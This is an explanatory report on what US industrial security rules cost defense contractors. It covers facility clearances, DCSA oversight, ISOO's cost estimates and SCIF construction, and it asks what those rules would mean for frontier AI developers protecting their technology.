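# What security costs US defense contractors, and what the same rules would cost frontier AI developers

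## How companies come to hold government secrets

The United States government pays private companies to build most of its weapons, satellites and intelligence software, and many of those companies cannot do the work without information that the government keeps from its adversaries. In return for access, they accept security rules. They submit their owners and managers to investigation, hire security staff, keep papers and computers in approved rooms, and let federal inspectors check their compliance. The companies bear part of the cost and pass part on to the government through higher prices.

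The rules also matter to firms that have never bid on a defense contract. Frontier AI developers, which train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, hold technology that foreign intelligence services would like to steal. The defense rules are an existing American model for how a private company might guard such technology.

### What the government protects

Six categories of information matter for the costs, and they fall under different rules.

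| Category | What it covers | Main rules for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Federal contract information | Unpublished information that the government supplies, or a company creates for it, under a contract | Clause 52.204-21 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation |
| Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | Government information that is not classified but still needs protection from general release | The federal standard NIST SP 800-171, through a clause in defense contracts |
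| Classified information | Information marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret | The NISPOM, a federal regulation |
| Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) | Classified information about intelligence sources, methods and analysis | Directives of the Director of National Intelligence; DoD Manual 5105.21 |
| Special access programs (SAPs) | Classified projects with extra limits on who may know of them | DoD Manual 5205.07 |
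| Export-controlled technology | Military technology and some civilian technology, whoever owns it | State Department rules for arms; Commerce Department rules for most other items |

An unpublished delivery schedule might count as federal contract information, which basic computer security is enough to protect. The engineering drawing of an aircraft part is more likely to be CUI, which requires much more protection. The second revision of NIST SP 800-171, the standard for protecting CUI, lists 110 security requirements. Defense contractors with CUI have had to follow the standard since 2017, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, a commentary from the think tank CSIS. The Pentagon has not settled how to check that they do. It suspended the next stage of its certification program, CMMC, in July 2026 and was still reviewing industry comments in September,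 according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026).

The three classification levels are based on how much a leak could harm national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. SCI and SAPs are additional restrictions on access to particular classified information, not levels above Top Secret. Even someone with a Top Secret clearance can't see that information until an official approves them for the program and briefs them, a step known as reading in. Work with SCI also has to happen in a specially accredited room, called a SCIF.

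Unlike the other categories, export controls apply even without a government contract. A company that designs a missile component with its own money is still subject to export law. The categories also overlap, so one drawing can be both CUI and export-controlled, and the company must then satisfy both sets of rules.

### The program and its rulebook

Federal agencies ran separate industrial security programs until January 1993, when an executive order replaced them with the National Industrial Security Program (NISP). Private companies may hold classified information under this program. Its rulebook, the NISP Operating Manual (NISPOM), is a binding federal regulation despite its name, and appears as Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Secretary of Defense issues the manual, and an office of the National Archives oversees policy.

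The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does the daily work. The Department of Defense (DoD, since September 2025 also styled the Department of War) formed it in 2019 by merging three older bodies. DCSA decides which companies may have classified access, inspects them and approves their classified computers, for DoD and, under agreements, for 35 other departments and agencies. *Industrial Security* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, 5,500 classified computer systems, and an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the federal government's classified contracts.

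DCSA had 479 people on this mission in fiscal year 2025 and spent $163.2 million, or roughly $13,000 per cleared facility. Its other large task, background investigations of individuals, cost $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year.

### From sponsor to inspection

A company enters the program by getting a facility clearance, the government's decision that it may have access to classified information. The term misleads people because it sounds like approval of a building. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025), a Pentagon-funded study of contractors' complaints, found newcomers who believed they had to build secure rooms to qualify. It also describes a company that already had the equivalent approval from an intelligence organization. When a military department asked for its facility clearance, the company did not recognize the term and went through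 the entire DoD process unnecessarily. MITRE wants the Pentagon to adopt the term "entity clearance" instead.

A company cannot apply for a facility clearance by itself. Under the NISPOM section *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR), a government contracting agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, which must need classified access for a legitimate government purpose. The usual proof of need is DD Form 254, according to *Facility security clearance basics*, a law firm guide from Cooley GO. The form is attached to a contract and states what classified information the contractor will see, at what level, and what safeguards it must have.

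The regulation allows sponsorship whenever a company needs access, including while companies are still competing for the work. But companies of all sizes told MITRE that agencies rarely release the DD 254 before they award the contract, so an uncleared newcomer lacks the document that would justify clearing it.

Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, the company has 20 days to upload its documents and 45 days to submit its key managers' clearance requests, according to *Getting a Facility Clearance & Considering FOCI* (Kitzman, 2025), a briefing by the DCSA official responsible for vetting companies. The documents depend on how the business is organized. They include a security agreement with the government and a questionnaire about foreign interests, Standard Form 328.

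DCSA then checks the package for completeness. Government officials told MITRE that more than half of first submissions contain errors or gaps. The companies did not dispute this, but complained that DCSA points out one error at a time and waits for the correction before pointing out the next.

**Ownership review.** DCSA examines whether the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that might expose classified information or harm performance of the contract, even if the foreign interest has never used that power. If DCSA finds FOCI, the company must agree to measures to contain it before getting a clearance.

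**Key managers.** At least three roles need people with clearances of their own:

- the senior management official, who answers for the whole security program;
- the facility security officer (FSO), who runs it from day to day;
- the insider threat official, who runs the effort to detect employees who might misuse their access.

The senior official appoints the other two in writing and may give both jobs to one employee, according to a neighboring section of the eCFR. DCSA can also require clearances for other executives. The agency may, at its own discretion, grant an interim facility clearance while the background investigations are under way.

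A facility clearance lets a company's cleared employees see classified information, but it does not let the company store any. DCSA must separately approve the company's ability to safeguard the material, and classified computers need their own authorization. Many companies never seek approval to store classified material. Their staff work at a government site or in a larger contractor's building, and DCSA lists them as "non-possessing" facilities. These companies don't have to pay for the rooms, alarms and networks that make up much of the cost of security.

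**Inspection.** The clearance has no fixed expiry date, but the company has to report changes in its ownership, managers and sites, and DCSA sends representatives to review its security. DoD guidance sets a general baseline of one review every 12 or 18 months. DCSA completed just over 4,600 reviews in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO, an average of about one every 2.7 years for each of the 12,500 facilities. Reviewing them all every 18 months would take more than 8,000 reviews a year. Part of the gap is probably due to non-possessing sites, many of which DCSA oversees from a central office.

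A company that fails to meet security requirements can lose the right to bid on new classified work while it fixes the problem, and in the worst case DCSA revokes its clearance. DCSA can also end a clearance because the company no longer needs access. The regulation doesn't specify how long that need must be absent, but a DCSA training guide cited by MITRE says 12 months without classified work, with no authority given for the number.

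The length of the whole process is hard to establish. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a recruiting site for cleared workers, quotes DCSA as saying it "is unable to provide a timeline due to many variables," and adds that no official average has been published. One large contractor calculated for MITRE that clearing an additional site took a little over seven months on average after it submitted the package, ranging from one to 17 months. That company was already cleared, so much of the paperwork repeated what DCSA had approved before, and the figure may be a poor guide to how long a first application takes.

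DCSA says it has since shortened the wait for selected startups. In September 2026 its chief operating officer, Blake Moore, described a "5-to-6X decrease" and credited it to automation and to handling requirements in parallel instead of one after another. *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, 2026) reports the claim without a starting figure, so the decrease cannot be converted into days.

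### Three kinds of cost

Some costs are one-time, such as buying safes, building a secure room, or hiring lawyers to work through the company's ownership forms. Others recur every year, such as the FSO's salary, alarm monitoring, software licenses and training. For the manager responsible for the security of classified computer systems, MITRE uses a Salary.com range of $119,000 to $164,000 a year, before benefits and office costs.

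Combining one-time and annual costs requires a guess about how long the one-time purchase will stay useful. Suppose a room costs $1 million. If the company uses it for classified contracts for ten years, the room adds $100,000 a year to the company's costs, ignoring interest. If the contracts end after two years, the room adds $500,000 a year.

The third cost comes from delays. While a newly hired engineer waits for access, the company pays a salary it cannot charge to the classified contract. A company whose clearance arrives late may lose the contract, a loss that does not appear on any invoice. Delays also occur after a company is first cleared. When it reports a change in its management or ownership, DCSA's online system blocks it from submitting further changes until DCSA has dealt with the first. Companies told MITRE that these blocks had lasted from a few days to more than a year.

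Companies seldom account for waiting time separately, so estimates of it rely heavily on assumptions. For example, some military departments require a government officer to read in contractor staff for SCI, and appointments can be a week or more away. MITRE assumes that 10,000 contractor employees need such a briefing each year and that a quarter of them wait five extra working days for a government officer, which comes to 100,000 lost hours. The 10,000 is a guess, since no unclassified count exists, and the total treats every waiting hour as wasted, though some of these people presumably had other work to do.

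### The FAST study and the limits of self-reports

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for federal agencies, conducted the FAST study for the Pentagon's intelligence and security office. The report is dated December 2025. Between July and November 2025, MITRE's researchers interviewed contractors, sent them questionnaires asking for costs, days and staff hours, and held four focus groups. They promised anonymity because some companies feared losing contracts if they complained openly.

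The study's headline number is 6,734, which MITRE describes in different places as people, companies and organizations. The number of organizations that supplied data is 105:

- 65 defense contractors, of which 28 were small businesses, 7 medium-sized, 18 large and 12 universities or colleges;
- 5 companies with no recent defense work;
- 21 firms that sell security services (19 in one passage of the text, though only 21 fits the total);
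- 14 industry councils and consortiums.

The remaining 6,629 are the companies that the service firms and industry bodies represent. MITRE did not collect answers from each of them, and a company that hires a security consultant and also belongs to a trade association could be counted twice. The statistical sample is 105 at most, and usually smaller, because not everyone answered every question. MITRE reports that 60 percent of responding academic institutions wanted the government to be their main or only sponsor, but that figure can refer to seven institutions at most.

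Self-reports like these are good evidence of what a company paid for a room and when its approval arrived. When firms of different sizes independently describe the same bottleneck, it is very likely real. Figures calculated from a company's own records, like the seven-month average, are more trustworthy than recollections, as are points on which both sides agree, such as the error rate in first submissions.

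They are much weaker evidence of what is typical. Companies with a grievance have more reason to spend an hour on a questionnaire, and companies that gave up on defense work are nearly absent. MITRE says it struggled to recruit firms outside the field. Respondents also have an interest in the answer, since contractors gain if the rules loosen and firms that sell compliance services gain if the rules look difficult. Reported costs may include cybersecurity that a careful company would have paid for anyway. MITRE chose to interview only a few government officials, so DCSA's account of the same delays is mostly missing.

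The study also left out several large items: the construction standards for SCIFs, the government's overhaul of personnel vetting, and export controls. It did not measure what the rules achieve. MITRE's team used its own judgment to weigh the security risk of relaxing a requirement, without data on how many thefts or leaks that requirement had prevented.

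## The official totals: what classification costs government and industry

MITRE's interviews cannot show what security costs industry as a whole. The only long public series of national totals comes from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that oversees policy for the NISP. Each year, ISOO collected cost estimates from federal agencies and an estimate for industry from the Pentagon, and reported both to the President. The last totals, in ISOO's *2017 Report to the President*, are for fiscal year 2017, when agencies spent an estimated $18.39 billion on classification and private companies spent an estimated $1.49 billion.

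ISOO later concluded in its *2021 Annual Report to The President* (2022) that the cost information it had collected for years was "neither accurate nor reliable." The totals still give a rough idea of scale, but the way agencies and companies arrived at them limits what anyone can conclude.

### What agencies counted

Agencies reported their costs on Standard Form 716, which has nine categories. *Agency Security Classification Costs Estimates* (2017) is the CIA's copy, released with the dollar amounts removed but the instructions intact. The table combines the category definitions in those instructions with the government-wide amounts for 2017.

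| Category | What it includes | 2017 cost |
|---|---|---|
| Classified information systems | Protecting and maintaining classified computers and communications | $6.59 billion |
| Management, oversight and planning | Inspections, accreditation, special access programs, investigations of security incidents | $5.45 billion |
| Physical security | Guards, alarms, fences, badges, visitor control | $2.63 billion |
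| Personnel security | Background investigations, clearance decisions, polygraphs | $2.14 billion |
| Education and training | Courses, training records, certification of security staff | $836 million |
| Classification management | Tracking, moving, archiving and destroying classified material | $388 million |
| Operations security and technical countermeasures | Hiding unclassified clues to secret activity; searching for listening devices | $238 million |
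| Declassification | Reviewing old records for release | $103 million |
| Unique items | Anything significant that fits nowhere else | $27 million |

The government's total includes part of the cost of letting industry handle secrets. Personnel security includes investigations of contractor employees, and the management category includes the government's work clearing and inspecting companies. The published figures give no way to separate these costs from the rest.

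Agencies had to leave out counterintelligence and the ordinary protection of people and property. They also counted an employee or other resource only if at least 51 percent of its time went to classified work. Ten guards who each spend 45 percent of the year protecting classified rooms would add nothing to the estimate. If they each spent 55 percent, all ten would apparently be counted at full cost.

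The biggest omission in the older reports was the intelligence agencies. The National Coalition for History, an association of historians' and archivists' groups, noted at the time that ISOO's total for 2009 excluded the CIA, the National Security Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office and three others because their costs were classified. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2010) objected that omitting the agencies that classify most intensively significantly limited the report's value.

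ISOO later addressed part of this objection. Its 2016 total of $16.89 billion included $2.38 billion for the intelligence community, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site for cleared workers. The CIA's blanked-out form suggests that figures for individual agencies remained secret.

### How the Pentagon estimated industry's costs

A task force of government and industry representatives began designing the industry estimate in 1995, and six industry groups accepted the method in February 1996. To avoid an expensive accounting exercise, they chose a two-question online survey that takes about 30 minutes, according to the Department of Defense's *Supporting Statement* (2020), part of its request to keep running the survey.

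The survey covers only facilities approved to store classified material, and the Pentagon counted 3,888 of them. GAO's more recent count of all cleared facilities is above 12,500, so more than two-thirds probably fall outside the survey. The companies that run those facilities still pay for a facility security officer, training and paperwork, but the industry total excludes these costs.

DCSA sorts the 3,888 facilities into five classes by the size and complexity of their security programs. The estimate then takes three steps:

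1. DCSA surveys all 513 facilities in the four larger classes and a random third of the 3,375 in the smallest class.
2. Each facility security officer reports the site's yearly spending on security labor and estimates what percentage of total security cost that labor represents. Dividing the first number by the second gives the site's total.
3. DCSA fills in missing answers from similar facilities, removes outliers, and calculates an average for each class. It multiplies each average by the number of facilities in the class and adds up the results.

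The second step depends heavily on the officer's guess at how much of the total goes to labor rather than to rooms, alarms and networks. If an officer reports $200,000 of labor and puts labor at 80 percent of the total, the estimate is $250,000. At 50 percent, it is $400,000. The Pentagon chose this shortcut because non-labor costs are "difficult to define and compile," in the words of an earlier, undated version of the Department of Defense's *Supporting Statement*.

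The method also handles outliers oddly. The 2020 version, in a companion Department of Defense document, removes answers more than 1.96 standard errors from the average. With a sample of about a thousand, this rule would normally discard more than nine answers in ten. DCSA probably meant standard deviations, which would give a much wider band. Even then, the rule would tend to lower the estimate, because security costs cannot fall below zero but can be very high, so most outliers are expensive sites.

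Another choice raised the estimate. According to the undated version, ISOO used the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval as its estimate of the maximum cost. The same document puts the margin of error for the smallest class within 10 percent of the average. That margin covers sampling error but not the errors that hundreds of security officers may have made in guessing the labor percentage. Between 66 and 72 percent of the facilities surveyed returned usable answers.

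### Why the government figure jumped and industry's did not

The table below gives figures from ISOO's reports for selected fiscal years, not adjusted for inflation. Where ISOO published only two of the three amounts, the third is calculated from those two.

| Fiscal year | Government | Industry | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $7.7 billion | $1.5 billion | $9.2 billion |
| 2007 | $8.65 billion | $1.26 billion | $9.91 billion |
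| 2010 | $10.17 billion | not shown | not shown |
| 2012 | $9.77 billion | $1.19 billion | $10.96 billion |
| 2016 | $16.89 billion | $1.27 billion | $18.16 billion |
| 2017 | $18.39 billion | $1.49 billion | $19.88 billion |

The government figure nearly doubled between 2012 and 2017, but a good part of the increase came from counting more costs. In 2014 the Pentagon widened what it counted as security for classified information systems, which nearly doubled the reported cost of that category, according to a National Archives announcement republished by Price (2015) in *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President (FY2014)*. Much of the added cost had presumably existed before.

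Adding the intelligence agencies could also explain up to about a third of the $6.72 billion rise in ISOO's published total between 2010 and 2016. The 2010 total still excluded the six large intelligence agencies, as the National Coalition for History pointed out, while the 2016 total included $2.38 billion for the intelligence community.

Some of the growth may be real. The total rose by another $1.5 billion in 2017, and ISOO mentioned no change of definition. About $1.2 billion of that came from management, oversight and planning, which rose 28 percent in one year. But this is the broadest category on the form, covering everything from testing locks to running special access programs. A jump there could easily come from an agency moving costs between categories or finding some it had missed.

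Industry's figure was almost the same in 2017 as in 2005, although consumer prices had risen by about a quarter. If those figures are right, contractors' spending fell by about a fifth in real terms. That is hard to believe, because the government reported steep increases for the same kind of work over that period.

The survey itself is a likelier explanation. The Pentagon broadened its accounting in 2014, but companies kept answering the same two questions. Much of the government's reported growth was in computer systems, and the industry survey captures a company's computer costs only if the security officer adjusts the labor percentage for them. An officer who writes "70 percent" every year will report flat costs even if the company's network bill doubles. The survey also leaves out cybersecurity for CUI, which grew more expensive after 2017.

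In 1997 the industry estimate fell by 73 percent while the government's rose by 28 percent. ISOO credited industry with a "dramatic" decrease and attributed the government's increase largely to better estimating. Better estimating probably explains the industry drop too, since companies could hardly have dismissed most of their guards and security staff within a year. The industry estimate also rose by almost 17 percent in 2017.

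### What the average facility costs

The industry total for 2016 was $1.27 billion across 3,888 facilities, an average of about $327,000 each. The 2017 total gives an average of about $383,000.

Few facilities are likely to spend close to that. The 21 largest include the kind of campus where a prime contractor builds aircraft or satellites, with its own guards and many secure rooms. The smallest class makes up 87 percent of facilities, and a typical one might be an office with a safe, an alarm and a security officer who also has another job. DCSA does not publish costs for each class, so the averages below are invented. They add up to roughly the 2016 total and show how widely costs could vary.

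| Class | Facilities | Invented average cost | Class total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA (largest) | 21 | $15 million | $315 million |
| A | 75 | $4 million | $300 million |
| B | 120 | $1.5 million | $180 million |
| C | 297 | $500,000 | $149 million |
| D (smallest) | 3,375 | $97,000 | $327 million |

In this example, the typical small site spends less than a third of the official average of $327,000, and the largest sites spend about 46 times that average. A startup that budgeted the average for a small office would set aside far too much, and a company that budgeted it for a large secure campus would be short by millions. Other invented numbers would fit the same total, such as an average of $150,000 for the smallest sites and about $1.5 million for the remaining 513.

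A facility is also a site, not a company. A large contractor may have dozens, and the survey does not combine them by owner. The prices of particular rooms, staff and networks are a better basis for a budget.

The industry total of $1.27 billion is more useful for judging scale. It was about 0.4 percent of the roughly $300 billion the Pentagon committed to contracts in 2016. Even if the survey missed two-thirds of the true cost, the share would be only a little over 1 percent.

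That percentage understates the burden on a company doing classified work, because most of the $300 billion was spent on things that involve little or no classified information, such as fuel, food, construction and medical care. If a tenth of the money went to classified contracts, the same security costs would be about 4 percent of those contracts' value. The comparison is also slightly mismatched because the industry total includes contractors that hold secrets for other departments.

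### What ISOO has published since 2017

In its 2017 report, which contained its last totals, ISOO warned that it could not audit or reconstruct what agencies submitted, and that agencies struggled to divide costs among overlapping categories. In 2004, ISOO had corrected the 2002 total on its *Most Recent Updates/Additions* page because one agency had over-reported its costs by about $76 million.

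The next annual report had no cost totals. It was 12 pages long, down from 69 the year before, according to *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019), a post on Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, which campaigns for the release of government records. ISOO's director, Mark Bradley, cited the difficulty of collecting and analyzing the agencies' statistics. A year later, in ISOO's *2019 Report to the President*, he announced an end to all "outdated and ineffective" data collections and planned a new questionnaire.

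The new questionnaire, delayed by the pandemic, asked for much less. Agencies reported how many people worked on declassification and on inspecting their own programs. The only cost they gave in dollars was for security clearance investigations, and even that number was erratic:

| Fiscal year | Reported cost of clearance investigations |
|---|---|
| 2021 | $1.5 billion |
| 2022 | $714 million |
| 2023 | just under $300 million |
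| 2024 | $983 million |

The 2023 figure is almost certainly wrong. It is about a quarter of what DCSA alone spends on background investigations, and only some of those investigations are for jobs without classified access.

ISOO itself doubted the numbers. When the reported cost halved in 2022, it thought the most likely reason was that agencies "simply counted differently" (*2022 Annual Report to the President*, 2023). After the second fall, ISOO (2024) said the lack of a standard costing method made the whole estimating process "useless." Its newest report, the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), again gives no overall total and leaves open whether the swings reflect changes in spending or in how agencies counted it.

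In 2018, ISOO proposed making classification costs a separate line in agency budgets, which would require agencies to track the spending during the year instead of reconstructing it afterward. ISOO cannot impose this change because the White House Office of Management and Budget sets budget rules. ISOO also has a staff of about 20, too few to audit dozens of agencies.

The legal duty to collect costs remains. A February 2026 copy of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Agency annual reporting requirements* still contains a section on accounting for them. It is less clear whether the industry survey continues. The Department of Defense sought to renew it in April 2020 in its *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2020), which listed 1,014 expected respondents. Federal approval for a survey lasts three years at most, so DCSA would have needed another renewal by about 2023. Even if companies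 still fill it in, the results no longer appear in ISOO's annual reports, and the $1.49 billion for 2017 remains the latest official figure for what classified work costs industry.

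## Building and accrediting a SCIF

Intelligence Community Directive 705, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), requires all work with sensitive compartmented information (SCI) to take place inside a SCIF. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, issued the directive.

SCIFs are a minority of the secure rooms in industry. Fisher (2026), who manages facility security at Honeywell Aerospace, writes in *Modernizing the Secure Area* that the most common type is the open storage area, a reinforced and alarmed room for ordinary classified work. The requirements and prices below apply to SCIFs.

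The directive is three pages long. The building rules are in a separate document, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020). The version in force is the 2021 edition, whose change log lists only a new chapter on staff from allied governments.

### What the room must have

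The requirements depend on how the company will use the room. In closed storage, staff lock all SCI in approved safes before they leave. In open storage they can leave it out, so the walls have to resist a break-in for longer. A company can avoid the stronger walls if it has "security in depth", meaning that other barriers surround the room, such as a guarded compound, a building with its own access controls, or a ring of alarmed offices.

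| Part of the room | Main requirements in the United States |
|---|---|
| Walls, floor and ceiling | Suggested standard wall: three layers of ⅝-inch wallboard on studs, with sound-absorbing fill, sealed from true floor to true ceiling. Open storage without security in depth also needs steel mesh or plywood. Floors and ceilings must give equal protection |
| Main door | Only one, with an approved deadbolt, a high-security combination lock and an access control device |
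| Emergency exits | No way to enter from outside; alarms on at all hours |
| Windows | As few as possible; none that open; alarms on any within 18 feet of the ground |
| Ducts and vents | Steel bars or grilles across openings larger than 96 square inches, unless one side is under six inches, with a hatch for inspecting them |
| Pipes and cables | As few openings as possible; no utilities passing through to other parts of the building without approval |
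| Alarm response | Within 15 minutes, or five for open storage without security in depth |

Much of this is ordinary building material. The standard wall uses the same wallboard as an office, but the builders have to stagger the seams, seal every gap at the top and bottom, and keep electrical outlets out of the wall. The finished wall should meet Sound Class 3, a rating meant to stop people outside from understanding a conversation inside. Ducts need acoustic treatment as well as bars, because one badly fitted duct can let speech out of the room even if the wall is built correctly.

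Electronic leakage is harder to budget for. Computers and cables give off faint signals that an eavesdropper may be able to turn back into data. The government's program for controlling these signals, code-named TEMPEST, also covers sound and vibration. WBDG, a site for federal building guidance, gives the example of a smartphone whose motion sensor picks up what someone is typing nearby.

The usual countermeasure is radio-frequency shielding, such as foil inside the walls, but the specification does not require it everywhere. A government specialist, the certified TEMPEST technical authority, reviews the plans and orders shielding if signals would still be too strong at the edge of the area that security staff control. A room in the middle of a large fenced campus may therefore need no foil, while an identical room that shares a wall with another tenant may need it on every surface.

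The rules also cover the building site, since a spy could hide a microphone in a wall before anyone moves in. The specification recommends using US companies and US citizens for design and construction. It also allows permanent residents, and the government can approve other foreign workers if the company takes extra precautions. Site security can include identity checks, searches at the gate and vehicle inspections, and the government may also require trained observers to watch the workers.

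### From sponsor to accreditation

A company can't build a SCIF on speculation and have it approved later. It needs a government sponsor, usually through a contract, according to Adamo Security's *An overview of what’s required*, a guide from a firm that advises on SCIF projects. The process then runs roughly as follows:

1. The sponsoring agency's accrediting official reviews the concept, including the location, the threats and the intended use.
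2. The TEMPEST specialist reviews the plans and recommends countermeasures.
3. A site security manager writes a construction security plan. The accrediting official must approve it before the company awards the building contract.
4. The site security manager inspects the work as it proceeds and reports any departure from the plan within three business days.
5. The company documents the finished room on a standard checklist, and the accrediting official decides whether to accredit it.

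Planning, construction and accreditation together take 12 to 24 months or longer in most cases, according to *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* by Cushman & Wakefield, a property broker that earns money when contractors commit to space early. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, puts accreditation alone at 12 to 18 months. Neither source gives data for its estimate, and the two are hard to reconcile unless the law firm's figure includes some of the construction.

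A long wait is expensive because a company usually gets a sponsor only when it wins a contract. If the contract runs for five years and the company needs 18 months to get an accredited SCIF, 30 percent of the term will have passed before its staff can do any SCI work on their own premises.

Some of the delay probably comes from a shortage of TEMPEST specialists. In *An Adamo security expert explains what the DIA RF memo says*, Adamo's president, Chance, reports direct contact with only one of them while consulting on hundreds of projects. Chance also found their guidance inconsistent from one project to the next. Adamo profits when the rules look difficult, but MITRE also found accreditation times uneven and unpredictable. *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*, from SAME, a society of military engineers, likewise reports that accrediting officials interpret the directive differently.

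This inconsistency comes partly from the specification, which lets the accrediting official accept a substitute for most standard measures if it protects equally well. That can save a company from rebuilding an adequate brick wall, but nobody can price the room until the official has ruled. If the ruling changes after the builders have closed the walls, the company may have to pay to rebuild them.

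Critics disagree about the remedy. Chance wants clearer and more consistent guidance. Spangler and Adler, two former government security officials, argue in *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities* that agencies already treat the directive too much like a checklist. They want officials to weigh the threat to each site and drop measures that it doesn't justify. More judgment would probably make some rooms cheaper but costs harder to predict. Small companies may care more about predictability, since they have no second room to use during a dispute with officials.

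### Construction costs

Trade estimates start at about $350 per square foot, and Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives $1,000 as the upper end. Fisher's estimate is several times the cost of ordinary office space. These figures come from an industry that sells secure space or has to pay for it, and it is seldom clear whether they include furniture, computers, shielding or security staff.

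The US Army Corps of Engineers has published a more transparent method for military projects, in USACE's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012). The planner starts with the cost per square foot of an ordinary administrative building, adds up factors for the type of SCIF, and multiplies the two. The result is the extra cost of making the space a SCIF, on top of the building itself. These are the factors for projects in the United States:

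| Feature | Construction factor | Security labor factor |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5,000 square feet | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 square feet | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Over 50,000 square feet | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Low or medium technical threat | 0 | 0.50 |
| No shielding, only soundproofing | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Shielding | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| US labor | 0.10 | 0 |

The Corps illustrates the method with a 43,400-square-foot brigade headquarters that contains an unshielded 7,500-square-foot SCIF. The headquarters costs $7.0 million. The SCIF takes up 17 percent of the floor area and adds $1.5 million for construction and $1.7 million for security labor, which raises the cost by 46 percent.

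The bulletin expired in 2014 and does not show how closely its factors matched the final costs of real projects. The threat factor is also doubtful for a contractor building in the United States. It covers the cost of observers who watch the builders, which the accrediting official might not require there, and the worksheet takes its threat categories from the specification's chapters on SCIFs overseas.

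The factors can still give a rough price for a small and a large SCIF today. The example below assumes that:

- the company already has finished office space in the United States, so only the extra cost of a SCIF counts;
- an ordinary administrative building costs $400 per square foot, up from $252 in the Corps's 2012 example;
- the $400 is the same for both sizes;
- the technical threat is low or medium.

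| Extra cost | 1,000 square feet | 20,000 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Construction, no shielding | $400,000 | $6.4 million |
| Security labor, no shielding | $400,000 | $7.2 million |
| **Total without shielding** | **$800,000** | **$13.6 million** |
| **Total with shielding** | **$1.12 million** | **$20 million** |
| Per square foot | $800 to $1,120 | $680 to $1,000 |

Without the threat factor, each figure per square foot falls by $200, to $600–$920 for the small SCIF and $480–$800 for the large one. Both fall within the trade range, which makes both sources a little more believable. The agreement may be partly luck, because the $400 is a guess and the Corps's factors are 14 years old.

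The method probably understates how much more small SCIFs cost per square foot. It makes the 1,000-square-foot SCIF only 12 to 18 percent more expensive per square foot than the large one, but every SCIF needs a main door, an alarm system, a security plan and an accreditation, whatever its size. A square room of 1,000 square feet also has about four and a half times as much wall per square foot of floor as a square room of 20,000. The Corps applies the same factor to everything under 5,000 square feet, so a 200-square-foot office would have the same estimated cost per square foot as a suite for 30 people.

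### Running costs

After accreditation, the company pays for rent, alarm monitoring, repairs and preparation for inspections. The security staff are a separate and often larger expense.

The biggest variable in cost may be the alarm response. A company with closed storage has 15 minutes to get someone to the SCIF after an alarm, so a contract guard service or a guard elsewhere on the site may be enough. Open storage without security in depth cuts the limit to five minutes. If no outside service can reliably arrive that fast, the company needs its own guards at all hours. Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, which costs about $394,000 at an assumed $45 per hour.

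The next table continues the example without shielding. It spreads the one-time cost over ten years without interest and assumes rent of $40 per square foot. The amounts for alarms and upkeep are guesses. The large site has one guard post and the small one has none.

| Yearly cost | 1,000 square feet | 20,000 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| One-time cost, spread over ten years | $80,000 | $1.36 million |
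| Rent | $40,000 | $800,000 |
| Alarms, repairs and inspections | $25,000 | $150,000 |
| Guard post | none | $394,000 |
| **Total** | **$145,000** | **$2.7 million** |

Funding a guard post just for the small SCIF would raise its yearly cost from $145,000 to about $539,000. Buying safes and putting everything away at night would be far cheaper.

Idle time also raises the cost per hour of use, because almost none of these costs fall when the room is empty. A small SCIF used 2,000 hours a year costs about $73 per hour. If the company has only eight hours of SCI work a week, or about 400 hours a year, the cost is more than $360 per hour.

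### The 2028 deadline and its withdrawal

Under the 2010 directive, an existing SCIF could keep operating under the standards that applied at its last accreditation. It had to meet current standards when it was reaccredited, unless the head of the intelligence agency granted a waiver. ODNI tightened this in March 2022 by requiring an expiration date on accreditations where applicable, according to Adamo Security's *What's different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*.

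Meanwhile, agencies were growing more worried about electronic eavesdropping. In November 2022 the Defense Intelligence Agency ordered shielding on every surface of all SCIFs, old and new, then withdrew the order four days later, as Chance recounts. In July 2023 the Navy ordered shielding for its own future SCIFs and any it renovated.

In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence required all SCIFs and special access program facilities to meet Directive 705 by the end of 2028, according to Fisher. Contractors had until the end of 2025 to draw up plans. Stolley and colleagues called this the largest update to SCIF standards since 2010, and expected that many existing SCIFs, if not most, would need a complete rebuild to add shielding. *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025), by the builder DAVIS Construction, specifies at least 40 decibels of shielding under the "new" guidelines,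 which would cut an escaping signal's power by a factor of 10,000.

But the 2021 technical specification still applies, and it leaves shielding to the TEMPEST specialist's judgment. On May 4, 2026, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew the requirement for compliance plans, according to Cushman & Wakefield, and contractors no longer have a single national deadline. Some in the industry seem to have missed the change, since in July Fisher's article still gave the 2028 date.

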